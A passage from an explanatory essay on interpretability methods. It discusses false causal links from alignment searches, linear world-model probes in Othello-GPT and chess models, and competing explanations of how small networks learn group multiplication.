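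Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. They used DAS to search the feed-forward block of layer 8, which seemed to contribute little to the task, and found a single direction there for the order of the names. The block has 3,072 neurons but only 768 outputs, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions in its activation space have no effect on later layers. They also found a direction in the residual stream just after this layer.

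They measured how much each swap reduced the model's log-odds for the correct name over the other. A reduction of more than 100% means the model prefers the other name on average.

| What was swapped | Cut in lead, feed-forward block | Answers flipped | Cut in lead, residual stream | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
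| All the activations | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |

In the feed-forward block, most of the effect disappeared without the disconnected part, and swapping all the activations slightly increased the lead. The residual stream direction passed both checks. (No part of the residual stream is disconnected from everything later, so the researchers removed the part that three attention heads central to the task can't read.)

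They also repeated the search after replacing the block's weights with random ones, and found a direction with an even stronger effect. This suggests that such a direction depends more on the block's position in the network than on what the block has learned.

### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call the feed-forward direction an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject this label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that a faithful variable will often include directions with no later effect, because ordinary activations vary in those directions too. In the copying network, for example, h₁ changes with every input.

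They also apply the test to h₃, removing the disconnected part of its direction. Only the combination 2h₂ + h₃ affects the output, so the useful part of the h₃ direction is the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2). With the same base and source, swapping along this vector raises the output only to 1.8, which is 20% of the full change. So by this test, h₃ would also be an illusion, even though h₃ produces the full change in the output.

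This result depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues instead describe the test as swapping the whole component along the vector's line, which changes the output to 5. But the useful part of the h₁ + h₂ direction lies on the same line, so h₁ + h₂ passes too. Neither version of the test gives a reason to accept h₃ and reject h₁ + h₂ in this network. The test can be more informative in GPT-2, where the block's useful part has hundreds of dimensions.

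Wu and colleagues also think the GPT-2 evidence is weak, because the swap flipped only 4.2% of the answers. But a swap can greatly reduce the original answer's lead without flipping the answer. Makelov and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that several components usually contribute to one signal and that three with an effect of this size would be enough to flip the answer.

The two groups disagree less about GPT-2 than their language suggests. Wu and colleagues ran the search themselves and found an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the feed-forward block. They concluded that the block carries hardly any information about name order. The two groups disagree more about how to interpret a swap that works through a normally inactive pathway.

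The choice of variables matters here, because we can describe the copying network with three new ones:

a = h₁ + h₂  
b = −h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃  
c = −h₁ + h₂ + h₃

The output is now a + c. On ordinary inputs, a equals x and alone determines the output. The variable b is disconnected, because it varies but has no effect, and c is dormant, because it stays at 0 on these inputs. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this, using the same axes with a different scale. Wu and colleagues say that the network copies its input in two ways, much as x − x + x does.

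For GPT-2, Makelov and colleagues reply that a similar change of variables would have to mix the feed-forward block's activations with the residual stream's. They think this would make explanations less principled, because different components seem to have different functions. They admit that the block might contain two name-order signals that cancel out, but think this is unlikely. The random-weight result suggests that almost any block in that position would seem to contain such signals, and it would be surprising if all of them took part in the task.

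I find no general rule in this exchange for telling a faithful direction from an unfaithful one.

 
Swapping all of a component's activations is a useful check, though, because it doesn't depend on how a search has divided them up.

### A gender neuron that does nothing

In 2026 Sutter and colleagues described a broader kind of false match, which they call a parasite feature. It combines one direction that separates inputs by some property with another that steers the output. The network may use both directions for unrelated purposes, whereas the earlier cases required a disconnected or dormant direction.

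Their thought experiment starts with a language model that matches verbs to subjects correctly. It continues both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" with "is". They then add a neuron that is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect the verb, and the new model behaves exactly like the old one on every input.

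A linear map can still make it look as if gender controls the verb. Let g be the gender neuron and let n be the model's activity along a direction for number, where a negative value leads to "is" and a positive one to "are". Suppose the alignment map uses g as the high-level variable and n − g as the spare coordinate. This is reversible, because adding the two coordinates gives n. Here is what happens when we swap the high-level variable and keep the spare coordinate fixed:

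| Sentence | g | n | n − g | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | −1 | −1 | 0 | is |
| Woman | 1 | −1 | −2 | is |
| Man, with the variable from "woman" | 1 | 1 | 0 | are |
| Woman, with the variable from "man" | −1 | −3 | −2 | is |

The swap in the third row makes the verb plural because keeping n − g fixed forces n to change along with g. If we use g and n as the variables instead, changing g alone doesn't change the verb. The claim that gender controls the verb therefore depends on which variables we choose.

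A rotation has less freedom, because it can't stretch one direction relative to another. If we swap along the diagonal between g and n, the "man" sentence moves only to g = 0 and n = 0, on the border between "is" and "are". To create the false link, a rotation would require a larger difference between the genders.

### When a false link is possible

Sutter and colleagues prove that a linear map can create such a link under three conditions:

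- Moving the activations far enough along some direction reliably produces one output, and moving them far enough the opposite way produces the other.
- Another direction separates the inputs into two classes, with a gap between them.
- The two directions don't lie on the same line, and each class is compact enough compared with the gaps between the classes and around the steering thresholds.

The last condition lets one amount of stretching work for every swap. The stretching must be large enough that a swap between classes changes the output, but small enough that a swap within a class does not. A similar theorem covers rotations, but it requires the classes to be much further apart.

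The proof treats an unchanged output as the right result for a swap within a class. This is correct only if the network's ordinary outputs already fit the algorithm. The gender example fails this requirement, because an algorithm that gives feminine subjects plural verbs predicts "are" for "The woman". Swapping that sentence's activations with themselves changes nothing under any map, so the model still outputs "is". Researchers can therefore reject the gender algorithm from ordinary outputs alone. A false link is harder to detect when the algorithm gives the right answers.

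### Gender and verb number in Pythia-1b

Sutter and colleagues looked for false links in real models using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. The map rotates all the activations, then applies another linear map to just two of the new coordinates. They swapped the first of these two coordinates.

They trained the map on 400 pairs of sentences to make a subject's gender control the verb's number in Pythia-1b. All the subjects were singular. On 50 new pairs, swaps strongly affected whether the model favoured singular or plural verbs, and the more flexible map worked better than a rotation. The same was true in Qwen2-1.5B. But in GPT-2 Medium a rotation did about as well, with a best score of 2.53 against 2.46 for the more flexible map. The scale is logarithmic, so a score of 2.5 means a swap made the intended kind of verb about 12 times as likely relative to the other kind.

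To see how the link worked, the researchers plotted the two coordinates as a plane. They moved the activations for randomly chosen sentences to points across the plane and recorded how each move changed the output. Masculine and feminine sentences formed two clusters along one diagonal, but moving activations to either cluster had little effect on the verb. The verb changed when the activations were moved along the other diagonal.

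In a simplified example, the clusters might be at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Replacing only the first coordinate moves a sentence to (−1, −1) or (1, 1), where none of the original sentences lie and where the model favours singular or plural verbs. The swap succeeds because it changes one coordinate without the other.

In the plot for genuine number agreement, by contrast, singular subjects lay in the region that produces singular verbs, and plural subjects in the region that produces plural verbs. The same direction could therefore both separate the inputs and steer the output.

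### The carry digit in Llama-3.1-8B

The second task was adding two-digit numbers. People usually add the ones digits first and carry a 1 if the result is more than 9. Researchers had proposed in an interpretability benchmark that language models might do the same, so one could plausibly expect to find a variable for the carry.

Adding 27 + 64 = 91 needs a carry, and adding 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't. If we replace the first sum's carry variable with the second's, the answer should fall from 91 to 81. Llama-3.1-8B answers over 99% of these problems correctly, but earlier researchers couldn't find the carry with a rotation. Sutter and colleagues got these swaps to produce the expected answers with the more flexible map, most successfully in layer 20.

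They then trained maps to make the same carry distinction change the answer by other amounts. For a change of 7, the swap above should turn 91 into 84, which makes no sense as a carry. Yet these maps reached at least 96.6% accuracy for every amount from 1 to 9. Success with a change of 10 is therefore poor evidence that the model uses a carry.

The plot gave more direct evidence. Problems with and without a carry formed separate clusters, but moving a problem from one cluster to the other didn't change its answer. The answer changed along the other diagonal, as in the gender task.

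The researchers also removed the plane from the model's activations. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at 99.12% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.13 points. The model therefore barely needs this plane to add. But language models can sometimes compensate for a missing component, an effect called self-repair, so a small drop doesn't prove that the model normally ignores the plane.

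The two directions are also less clearly unrelated here than in the gender task. Sutter and colleagues don't fully define causal independence, but they suggest that two directions are independent if they represent unrelated concepts, or if moving along one doesn't affect the threshold for steering with the other. A carry is clearly related to the tens digit, so the case against this variable depends on the plot, the other amounts and the ablation. Together these are good evidence that the map created the link. Llama could still have a carry variable elsewhere, or encode one non-linearly.

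### The variables Llama uses to add

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found a different set of variables for addition in the same model. Llama represents the sum as positions on several circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A number's position on each circle depends on its remainder when divided by the period:

| Sum | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
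| 81 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 31 | 81 |
| 91 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 11 | 41 | 91 |

The larger circles distinguish 81 from 91 without a separate carry variable. The smaller circles help the model avoid nearby wrong answers. Switching off two neurons for the circle with period 2 made the model assign more probability to neighbouring numbers of the wrong parity.

The sum and the carry are different variables, and neither determines the other. Both 27 + 64 and 30 + 61 equal 91, but only the first needs a carry. Feucht and colleagues also found that the sum emerges in layer 18. If the model works the same way on the problems that Sutter and colleagues used, a carry in layer 20 would come too late to help compute the sum.

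The ablation evidence is much stronger for these variables. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of its feed-forward block, that write to the circles. Switching them off reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the block's other neurons left it at 86%. Removing 28 neurons isn't the same as removing a plane, so we can't compare the two drops exactly, but these neurons clearly matter for addition.

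The variables also work on other tasks. To find the month six months after August, Llama computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. When the researchers moved the relevant activity from this question into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to output 14, or sometimes 114. Moving activity from 6 + 8 into a question about months could make it output "February". A link created by a search on one task would be unlikely to transfer this way.

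Feucht and colleagues found the relevant subspaces with DAS, so their results don't count against the method. Besides a high IIA, their evidence included transfer between tasks and the neurons that compute the sum. Some uncertainty remains because they had to amplify the circular features tenfold to steer the model's answers reliably, and they may have missed some neurons for the larger circles.

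### Activations that ordinary inputs don't produce

Researchers can also check for the unusual activations that DAS and similar methods often produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* calls these activations "divergent representations" and shows why they are hard to avoid. Suppose the activations for a class of inputs fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. Enough swaps will also produce points outside almost any other shape, except a box whose sides line up with the axes.

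One measure of this divergence is the earth mover's distance, the least total movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. This distance was larger between altered and natural activations than between two sets of natural ones for Boundless DAS, sparse autoencoders and a third method.

Divergence can be harmless if it doesn't affect the computation a researcher wants to explain. It is a problem if it activates a hidden pathway that makes a false hypothesis look correct, or if it changes behaviour the researcher isn't measuring. A change that cancels out before the output doesn't affect a claim about the output, but it could invalidate a claim about the layers in between.

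The copying network shows that distance from ordinary activations isn't enough to determine whether a divergence is harmful. Its ordinary activations all have the form (x, 0, x). Swapping h₁ + h₂ gave (3, 2, 1), about 2.4 units from the nearest ordinary point. Swapping h₃ gives (1, 0, 5), which is further away, at about 2.8 units. But this second divergence doesn't affect the output, because it comes from a mismatch with h₁, which the output doesn't depend on.

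A false link can also produce activations that look normal. In the gender example, the successful swap moved the "man" sentence to g = 1 and n = 1, the values we would expect for "The women next to the counter", which correctly takes "are". Researchers would see nothing unusual if they compared these activations with those from English sentences in general. They would have to compare them with the singular sentences in the experiment to see that the swap had changed the subject's number as well as its gender.

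## Othello: black and white discs, or mine and yours

The searches in the previous section produced variables that the networks didn't use. Researchers can also miss a variable that a network does use, because they look for it under the wrong labels. This happened with Othello-GPT, a small transformer that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) built it for *Emergent World Representations* to test whether a network that only predicts sequences would develop an internal representation of the board.

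In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. The trapped discs then flip to that colour. The network was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares such as "D3, E3", with no board, colours or rules. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. Memorising games can't explain this, because a network trained without one of the four opening moves still predicted illegal moves only 0.02% of the time.

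### Reading the board with probes

Li and colleagues used probes, small classifiers that predict a concept from activations, to look for the board state inside the model. Each probe took the 512 activations at one layer and predicted whether a given square was black, white or empty. A linear probe computes one weighted sum of the activations for each label and predicts the label with the largest sum. A non-linear probe has a hidden layer, so it can combine several pieces of information before predicting a label.

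Li and colleagues' linear probes misclassified more than 20% of squares in every layer, not much better than the error rate of about 27% on an untrained network. Their non-linear probes misclassified only 1.7% in the best layer, compared with about 26% on the untrained network. The trained network therefore seemed to represent the board non-linearly.

They then adjusted the activations in small steps until the non-linear probe classified one square as a different colour. The network's predictions changed to moves that would be legal on the edited board, even for boards that no legal game could produce.

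### Changing the labels

In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda recounts that a single neuron gave the clue to a simpler description. It seemed to respond on odd-numbered moves when D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even-numbered moves when D1 was black and E2 was white. These two conditions are the same if we describe the discs relative to the player about to move, because in both cases D1 holds the opponent's disc and E2 holds the player's own.

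Nanda trained linear probes on only the odd moves or only the even moves, and they were nearly perfect. A probe trained on one group also worked reasonably well on the other when Nanda reversed its answers. A single linear black/white probe fails across both groups because its answers would have to be reversed for one of them.

Two papers from 2023 tested the new labels in full: Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, and Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*. They called a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Here are Hazineh and colleagues' accuracies for linear probes, in percent, with Li and colleagues' non-linear probes for comparison:

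| Layer | Linear, black/white | Linear, mine/yours | Non-linear, black/white |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.7 | 90.8 | 88.7 |
| 2 | 75.8 | 94.8 | 92.5 |
| 3 | 75.7 | 97.1 | 95.2 |
| 4 | 75.7 | 98.3 | 96.6 |
| 5 | 75.6 | 99.1 | 97.6 |
| 6 | 75.4 | 99.5 | 98.2 |
| 7 | 74.9 | 99.5 | 98.3 |
| 8 | 74.9 | 99.5 | 95.4 |

An accuracy of 75% is only slightly better than a probe could get by identifying every empty square and guessing the colour of each disc at random. On average about 47% of the squares are empty, so that probe would score about 73%. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, used a tougher baseline, a classifier that is given information about who placed each disc but doesn't compute the flips. On the black/white labels, this baseline scored 80% and a linear probe 74%. On the mine/yours labels, the baseline scored 81% and a linear probe 99%, so only the mine/yours probe gives good evidence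 that the network tracks flips.

The two sets of labels are related by exclusive-or, like green and grue. Let c be 0 for a black disc and 1 for a white one, and let t be 0 if black is about to move and 1 if white is. Then m = c ⊕ t is 0 for "mine" and 1 for "yours":

| Disc | Player to move | c | t | m = c ⊕ t | New label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | 0 | 0 | 0 | Mine |
| Black | White | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yours |
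| White | Black | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yours |
| White | White | 1 | 1 | 0 | Mine |

The translation back is c = m ⊕ t. If we plot m against t, the black discs lie at two opposite corners of a square and the white discs at the other two, so no straight line separates them. This is why a linear probe fails on colour even when the activations contain both m and t. A non-linear probe needs only two hidden neurons to recover the colour:

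c = ReLU(m + t) − 2 × ReLU(m + t − 1)

Nanda suspected that the original non-linear probe had learned something like this. If so, the probe's score partly reflected computation done by the probe rather than by the network. Non-linear alignment maps carry the same risk.

Black moves first and the players alternate, so the move number usually gives t. It can give the wrong t after a player has no legal move and must pass, because the move lists don't mark passes. Garg found that the network's top prediction was legal 98.67% of the time after a pass, so the network probably doesn't compute whose turn it is just by counting moves.

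### Which causal claims depend on the labels

At a fixed move, t is constant, so the two descriptions differ only in their names. If black is about to move, "D3 would be legal if this disc were black" and "D3 would be legal if this disc were mine" are the same claim. Interventions should therefore succeed with either set of labels, and they do. Nanda and colleagues counted as errors the legal moves missing from the network's top predictions and the illegal moves among them, judging legality by the edited board. For edits that flipped one disc, the average was 2.72 errors with the activations unchanged and 0.12 with Li and colleagues' method. Simply adding a "mine" or "yours" vector at every layer reduced it to 0.10. Adding an "empty" vector to remove a disc reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

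The descriptions come apart when we ask what would happen if it were the other player's turn. Suppose a row contains a black disc, a white disc and an empty square, and consider only the discs in that row:

| Change | Row | Player to move | New labels | Is the empty square a legal move? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Black, white, empty | Black | Mine, yours, empty | Yes |
| Switch player, keep colours | Black, white, empty | White | Yours, mine, empty | No |
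| Switch player, keep labels | White, black, empty | White | Mine, yours, empty | Yes |

Whose turn it is affects which moves are legal if we hold the disc colours constant, but not if we hold the labels "mine" and "yours" constant, because Othello's rules treat the two players alike. Both answers are correct, because switching the player while keeping the labels means recolouring every disc, which is a different change from switching the player alone.

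Claims about what a move changes also depend on the labels. An unflipped disc keeps its colour but switches between "mine" and "yours", because the other player is now about to move. A flipped disc changes colour but stays "yours", because it belonged to the opponent before the move and now belongs to the player who just moved, who has become the opponent. So among the discs already on the board, only the flipped ones change under black/white labels, and only the unflipped ones change under mine/yours labels.

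Mine/yours can still suit a transformer even though most discs change label on every move, because a transformer doesn't have to update one stored board. At each move it can draw on all the earlier moves again, through components called attention heads. Nanda et al. and Hazineh et al. both found some heads that draw only on the current player's earlier moves and others that draw only on the opponent's. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* suggests, as a rough approximation, that attention layers also copy the colour of each square from previous moves. If a disc hasn't flipped since, a mine/yours label copied from the player's own previous turn would still be right, but one copied from the opponent's turn would need reversing.

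### Chess and other rules

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained similar networks on 16 million chess games between people. The best linear probes identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, compared with about 75% in untrained networks. To remove a piece that the network was about to move, Karvonen subtracted that piece's vector from the activations. This edit raised the share of the network's moves that were legal on the board without the piece from about 41% to as much as 92%.

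These results match the ones for Othello, but they don't show which labels suit the chess network better. Karvonen trained one set of probes for white's moves and another for black's. Within each set, the white pieces always belong to the player about to move or always to the opponent, so the two labelings are equivalent. To tell the labelings apart, a researcher could train a probe on white's moves and test it on black's, as Nanda did with odd and even moves.

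Chess also lacks the symmetry that makes mine/yours labels convenient in Othello. White's and black's pawns move in opposite directions, so "my pawn on e4" can move to e5 if I am white but to e3 if I am black. Even with mine/yours labels, the legal moves depend on whether white or black is to move.

The Othello finding holds across different networks and rules. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* reports that seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, learned the board layout. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) changed the rules. In one variant, trapped discs disappear instead of flipping, and a move is legal if it is next to one of the player's own discs. Linear probes for mine, yours and empty worked in every variant. In networks trained on two games at once, vectors from one game's probes could edit the network's representation of the other game's board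 almost as well as vectors from that game's own probes.

Chawla and colleagues also trained a network on ordinary Othello together with a version that scrambled the names of the squares. The probe directions for the two versions had a similarity of only 0.03, about what chance would give. After a single rotation at each layer, the similarity rose to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions rotated to match as well as possible. The network represented the two boards in the same way up to a rotation, but comparing the directions without rotating them would have missed this. All these variants treat the two players alike, so they don't show which labels would work best in a game that treats them differently.

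### Rules for neurons, and squares separate from colours

Later work used the mine/yours labels to explain what individual neurons do. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, fitted a small decision tree to each neuron, a series of yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. A typical rule is "C0 is empty, D1 is yours and E2 is mine", which describes a diagonal that makes C0 a legal move. With black/white labels, the same rule would need one version for each player.

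Singh and colleagues tested the rules by switching off the neurons for one such pattern. Outside the central 16 squares, the probability of the move fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of cases, but in only 8% of cases when a different pattern made the move legal. The neurons therefore contribute to the behaviour their rules describe, but the network must also have other ways to predict these moves. The decision trees could use only mine/yours labels, so the experiment doesn't measure how much worse black/white labels would have done.

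Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, propose a further change of variables. An ordinary set of linear probes has a separate direction for each combination of square and label, or 64 × 3 = 192 in all. It treats "C3 is mine" and "C4 is mine" as unrelated, although they share a label. A tensor-product probe learns one vector r for each square and one vector f for each label. It converts the activations into a matrix B with a linear map, then scores each combination:

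score(square, label) = rᵀBf

For each square, the probe predicts the label with the highest score. With 52 numbers per square and two per label, it reached 99% accuracy using 57.5% as many parameters as the linear probes. Compressing the linear probes to the same size by a standard method reduced their accuracy to 85%, so the saving depends on separating squares from labels. The square vectors also reflected the board's layout. About 60% of each square's nearest neighbours among the vectors were its neighbours on the board, well above the share in two control experiments.

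Lee and colleagues could recover the original 192 directions almost exactly from the new probe. Edits with either description left almost no errors in the predicted moves, even when they changed several squares at once. The claim that changing C3 from "mine" to "yours" alters the legal moves therefore holds in both descriptions. These edits don't test whether the network stores squares and labels separately, and Lee and colleagues don't claim that it does.

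### Does easy reading show what the network uses?

Hazineh and colleagues found that linear probes can read the board easily in layers where editing it does nothing. The variables a probe reads best are therefore not necessarily the ones the network uses, even though its later layers can read them easily too. When they edited one layer at a time, the edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits to the last two layers had no effect on the next move, although the probes there were 99.5% accurate. Linear probes could also read the board in a network with only one layer, but editing it didn't change the predictions as expected.

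Even if the network uses its representation of the board, it may have other ways to find legal moves. For positions late in the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, possibly because few squares are empty by then and most of those are legal, so a simpler rule may be enough. Yet editing the board representation still worked in the second half of the game, reducing the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11.

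Whether a representation counts as linear can also depend on which quantity we choose to measure. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that calculates gravity and has a neuron whose activation equals the square of the distance between two objects. This neuron is a linear representation of distance squared, the quantity in Newton's law, but a non-linear representation of distance.

For Othello-GPT, the best evidence for mine/yours is that the same vectors work for both players. Adding the "mine" vector for a square makes the network treat the disc there as black when black is about to move, and as white when white is. We can also describe this edit in terms of black and white, but then we have to specify whose turn it is. Both descriptions give the same legal moves after each edit, but only with mine/yours does the same change to the activations always set the same variable to the same value.

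## Group multiplication: rival accounts of the same networks

Translating between the two sets of labels for an Othello board is easy. It is harder to compare explanations that describe different computations, as happened with small networks trained to multiply the elements of a group. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that these networks multiply matrices. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, copied their set-up and concluded that the networks keep track of cosets, which are a way of sorting a group's elements. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, then proposed an explanation meant to cover what both teams had seen. (This is a different Wu from the one who replied to Makelov.)

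### Groups, cosets and matrices

A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into another element of the set. The rule must be associative, so that (xy)z = x(yz). The set must contain an identity element, which leaves every element unchanged when combined with it, and every element must have an inverse, which combines with it to give the identity.

The moves that put an equilateral triangle back onto itself form a group with six elements. We can leave the triangle alone, rotate it by a third of a turn in either direction, or flip it so that one corner stays in place and the other two swap. To combine two moves, we make one after the other. The six moves correspond to the six ways to reorder the three corners.

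A subgroup is a subset that is itself a group. For example, leaving the triangle alone and swapping corners 2 and 3 form a subgroup, because both keep corner 1 in place. If we combine every element of a subgroup with one further element, we get a coset. The cosets of this subgroup sort the six moves by where corner 1 ends up:

| Corner 1 ends up in place | Moves in the coset |
|---|---|
| 1 | Leave alone; swap 2 and 3 |
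| 2 | Rotate one way; swap 1 and 2 |
| 3 | Rotate the other way; swap 1 and 3 |

Combining the elements in the opposite order gives cosets that sort the moves by which corner ends up in place 1.

A matrix representation ρ assigns each group element x a matrix ρ(x) so that ρ(x)ρ(y) = ρ(xy). Each move of the triangle rotates or flips the plane, so we can represent it by a 2-by-2 matrix. The simpler sign representation assigns 1 to the identity and the rotations, and −1 to the flips. A representation is irreducible if we can't split it into smaller ones, and every finite group has finitely many irreducible representations.

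All three teams studied S₅, the group of 120 ways to reorder five objects. The network receives two reorderings, x and y, and must identify their product xy, the result of doing y and then x. Each of its 128 hidden neurons adds one number that depends on x to another that depends on y, then applies ReLU. The network scores each possible answer with a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs. These networks memorise their training pairs early and begin to answer new pairs correctly only much later, a delay known as grokking.

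### Multiplying matrices

Chughtai and colleagues take the matrices ρ(x), ρ(y) and ρ(xy) as the high-level variables. In their account, the network looks up the first two and multiplies them to get the third. It then scores each candidate answer z by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(xy)ρ(z⁻¹), where z⁻¹ is the inverse of z. If z is correct, this product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. In the triangle's 2-by-2 representation, the score is 2 for the correct answer, 0 for answers that differ from it by a flip, and −1 for answers that differ from it by a rotation.

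Their main network used only two of S₅'s representations, the sign and the "standard" one, which has 4-by-4 matrices. These two accounted for nearly all the variation in the input weights. The corresponding traces accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the scores, and removing the rest reduced the loss by 70%. The researchers could also recover ρ(xy) from the hidden activity almost exactly. Removing the standard part of ρ(xy) raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, compared with about 4.79 for a network that gives every answer the same score. Removing the parts for ρ(x) and ρ(y) made no difference.

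The researchers found the same pattern in networks trained on six other groups, including addition modulo 113. Networks trained from different random starts often learned different representations, so they concluded that the general algorithm is universal but the particular features are not. But they didn't fully explain how a layer of ReLU neurons multiplies matrices. ρ(xy) accounted for only 11.3% of the variation in the activity of the "standard" neurons.

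### Keeping track of cosets

Stander and colleagues noticed that the number a neuron receives from x often takes only a few distinct values, one for each coset of some subgroup. They searched all 156 subgroups of S₅ for the one that best matched each neuron. For most neurons, almost none of the variation was within cosets. In their account, the high-level variables record which cosets the product xy belongs to, for example whether xy moves the object in place 5 to place 1.

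In one of their examples, a neuron helps test whether the product moves the object in place 5 to place 1. Suppose y moves the object in place 5 to place j, and x moves the object in place k to place 1. The neuron receives 6 − 2k from x and 2j − 6 from y, for a total of 2(j − k). If j = k, the total is 0 and the product makes the move. If j is greater than k, the neuron is active, which rules the move out. If j is less than k, ReLU turns the negative total into 0, so another neuron with the signs reversed has to cover those cases. The answers to all 25 such questions, one for each pair of starting and finishing places, identify the reordering.

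To test the account, the researchers removed the neurons whose values didn't concentrate on cosets. Accuracy stayed the same in 126 of 128 networks and fell to 99% and 98% in the other two. The researchers found no evidence of matrix multiplication except with the sign representation, whose matrices are single numbers.

They argued that the scores resemble traces because the network in effect counts the cosets that xy and z share. For the standard representation, the trace is one less than the number of objects that xy and z send to the same place. In the triangle, the correct answer agrees with xy on all three corners and scores 2, while an answer that differs from xy by a flip agrees on one corner and scores 0. A network that counted agreements would therefore produce the same pattern of scores as one that multiplied matrices.

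### Vectors that the matrices permute

Wu and colleagues found a structure that connects the two accounts. The 2-by-2 matrices only permute the three vectors from the centre of the triangle to its corners. They call any such set a ρ-set. The standard representation of S₅ has a ρ-set of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions.

In their account, each neuron has two vectors, u and v, from the same ρ-set. Another vector, w, is the same for all the neurons that use this ρ-set. The neuron receives u·ρ(x)w from x and −w·ρ(y)v from y, and its output weight for the answer z is −u·ρ(z)v. Adding up the neurons for every pair of vectors gives the score:

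score(z) = −Σ (u·ρ(z)v) × ReLU(u·ρ(x)w − w·ρ(y)v)

Since the matrices only permute the vectors, we can relabel the terms so that x, y and z appear only in the combination g = x⁻¹zy⁻¹. This is the identity exactly when z is correct:

score(z) = −Σ (u·ρ(g)v) × ReLU(w·(u − v))

When z is correct, u·v is largest for the pairs in which u and v are the same vector. These pairs would lower the score most, but their ReLU term is 0. For example, suppose w has dot products of 1, 0 and −1 with the vectors for corners 1, 2 and 3. The triangle's six candidate answers then have these scores:

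| Move g | Trace | ρ-set score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave alone (correct answer) | 2 | 2 |
| Swap 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Swap 2 and 3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Swap 1 and 3 | 0 | −1 |
| Rotate one way | −1 | −1 |
| Rotate the other way | −1 | −1 |

The traces account for 80% of the variation in the ρ-set scores. Keeping only that part gives exactly the trace column and increases the correct answer's lead from 1.5 to 2. We might therefore also expect a ρ-set network to produce the results Chughtai and colleagues found for S₅, where the traces explained most of the scores and removing the rest reduced the loss.

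### Evidence that separates the accounts

The weights distinguish the accounts better than the scores do. Wu and colleagues prove that the numbers a neuron receives from one input have the ρ-set form if and only if they use a single irreducible representation and are constant on cosets. Chughtai and colleagues had found the first property, and Stander and colleagues the second. Neither property implies the other. The trace of the standard representation uses one representation but isn't constant on cosets, because it has its highest value only at the identity. A function that is 1 on a coset and 0 elsewhere is constant on cosets but always uses the trivial representation (which gives every element the number 1) and at least one other.

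The ρ-set account also explains a result that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. S₅ has two irreducible representations with 4-by-4 matrices, but networks learn the standard one much more often. The standard representation's smallest ρ-set has 5 vectors, so it needs 5² = 25 neurons to cover every pair, while the other's has 10 vectors and needs 100 neurons. Across all of S₅'s representations, the size of the smallest ρ-set correctly predicts which ones networks learn more often, whereas matrix size does not.

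Stander and colleagues found another pattern that the matrix account doesn't predict. The output weights of neurons that track the same coset have an average correlation of 81.4%. For neurons that track corresponding cosets of different subgroups, such as the subgroups that keep object 1 or object 2 in place, the average is −0.2%, even though these neurons often use the same representation.

Part of the ρ-set structure seems to follow from how networks learn. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that training drives each neuron to a single irreducible representation, together with its complex conjugate if that is different. They also prove that the coefficient matrix for each set of weights has rank one, so it reduces ρ(x) to a single number, u·ρ(x)w, using two vectors u and w. Their proof assumes that neurons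 square their inputs instead of applying ReLU, that training uses every pair, and that the network's scores start small. It doesn't require u and w to come from a ρ-set, so it doesn't explain the coset pattern.

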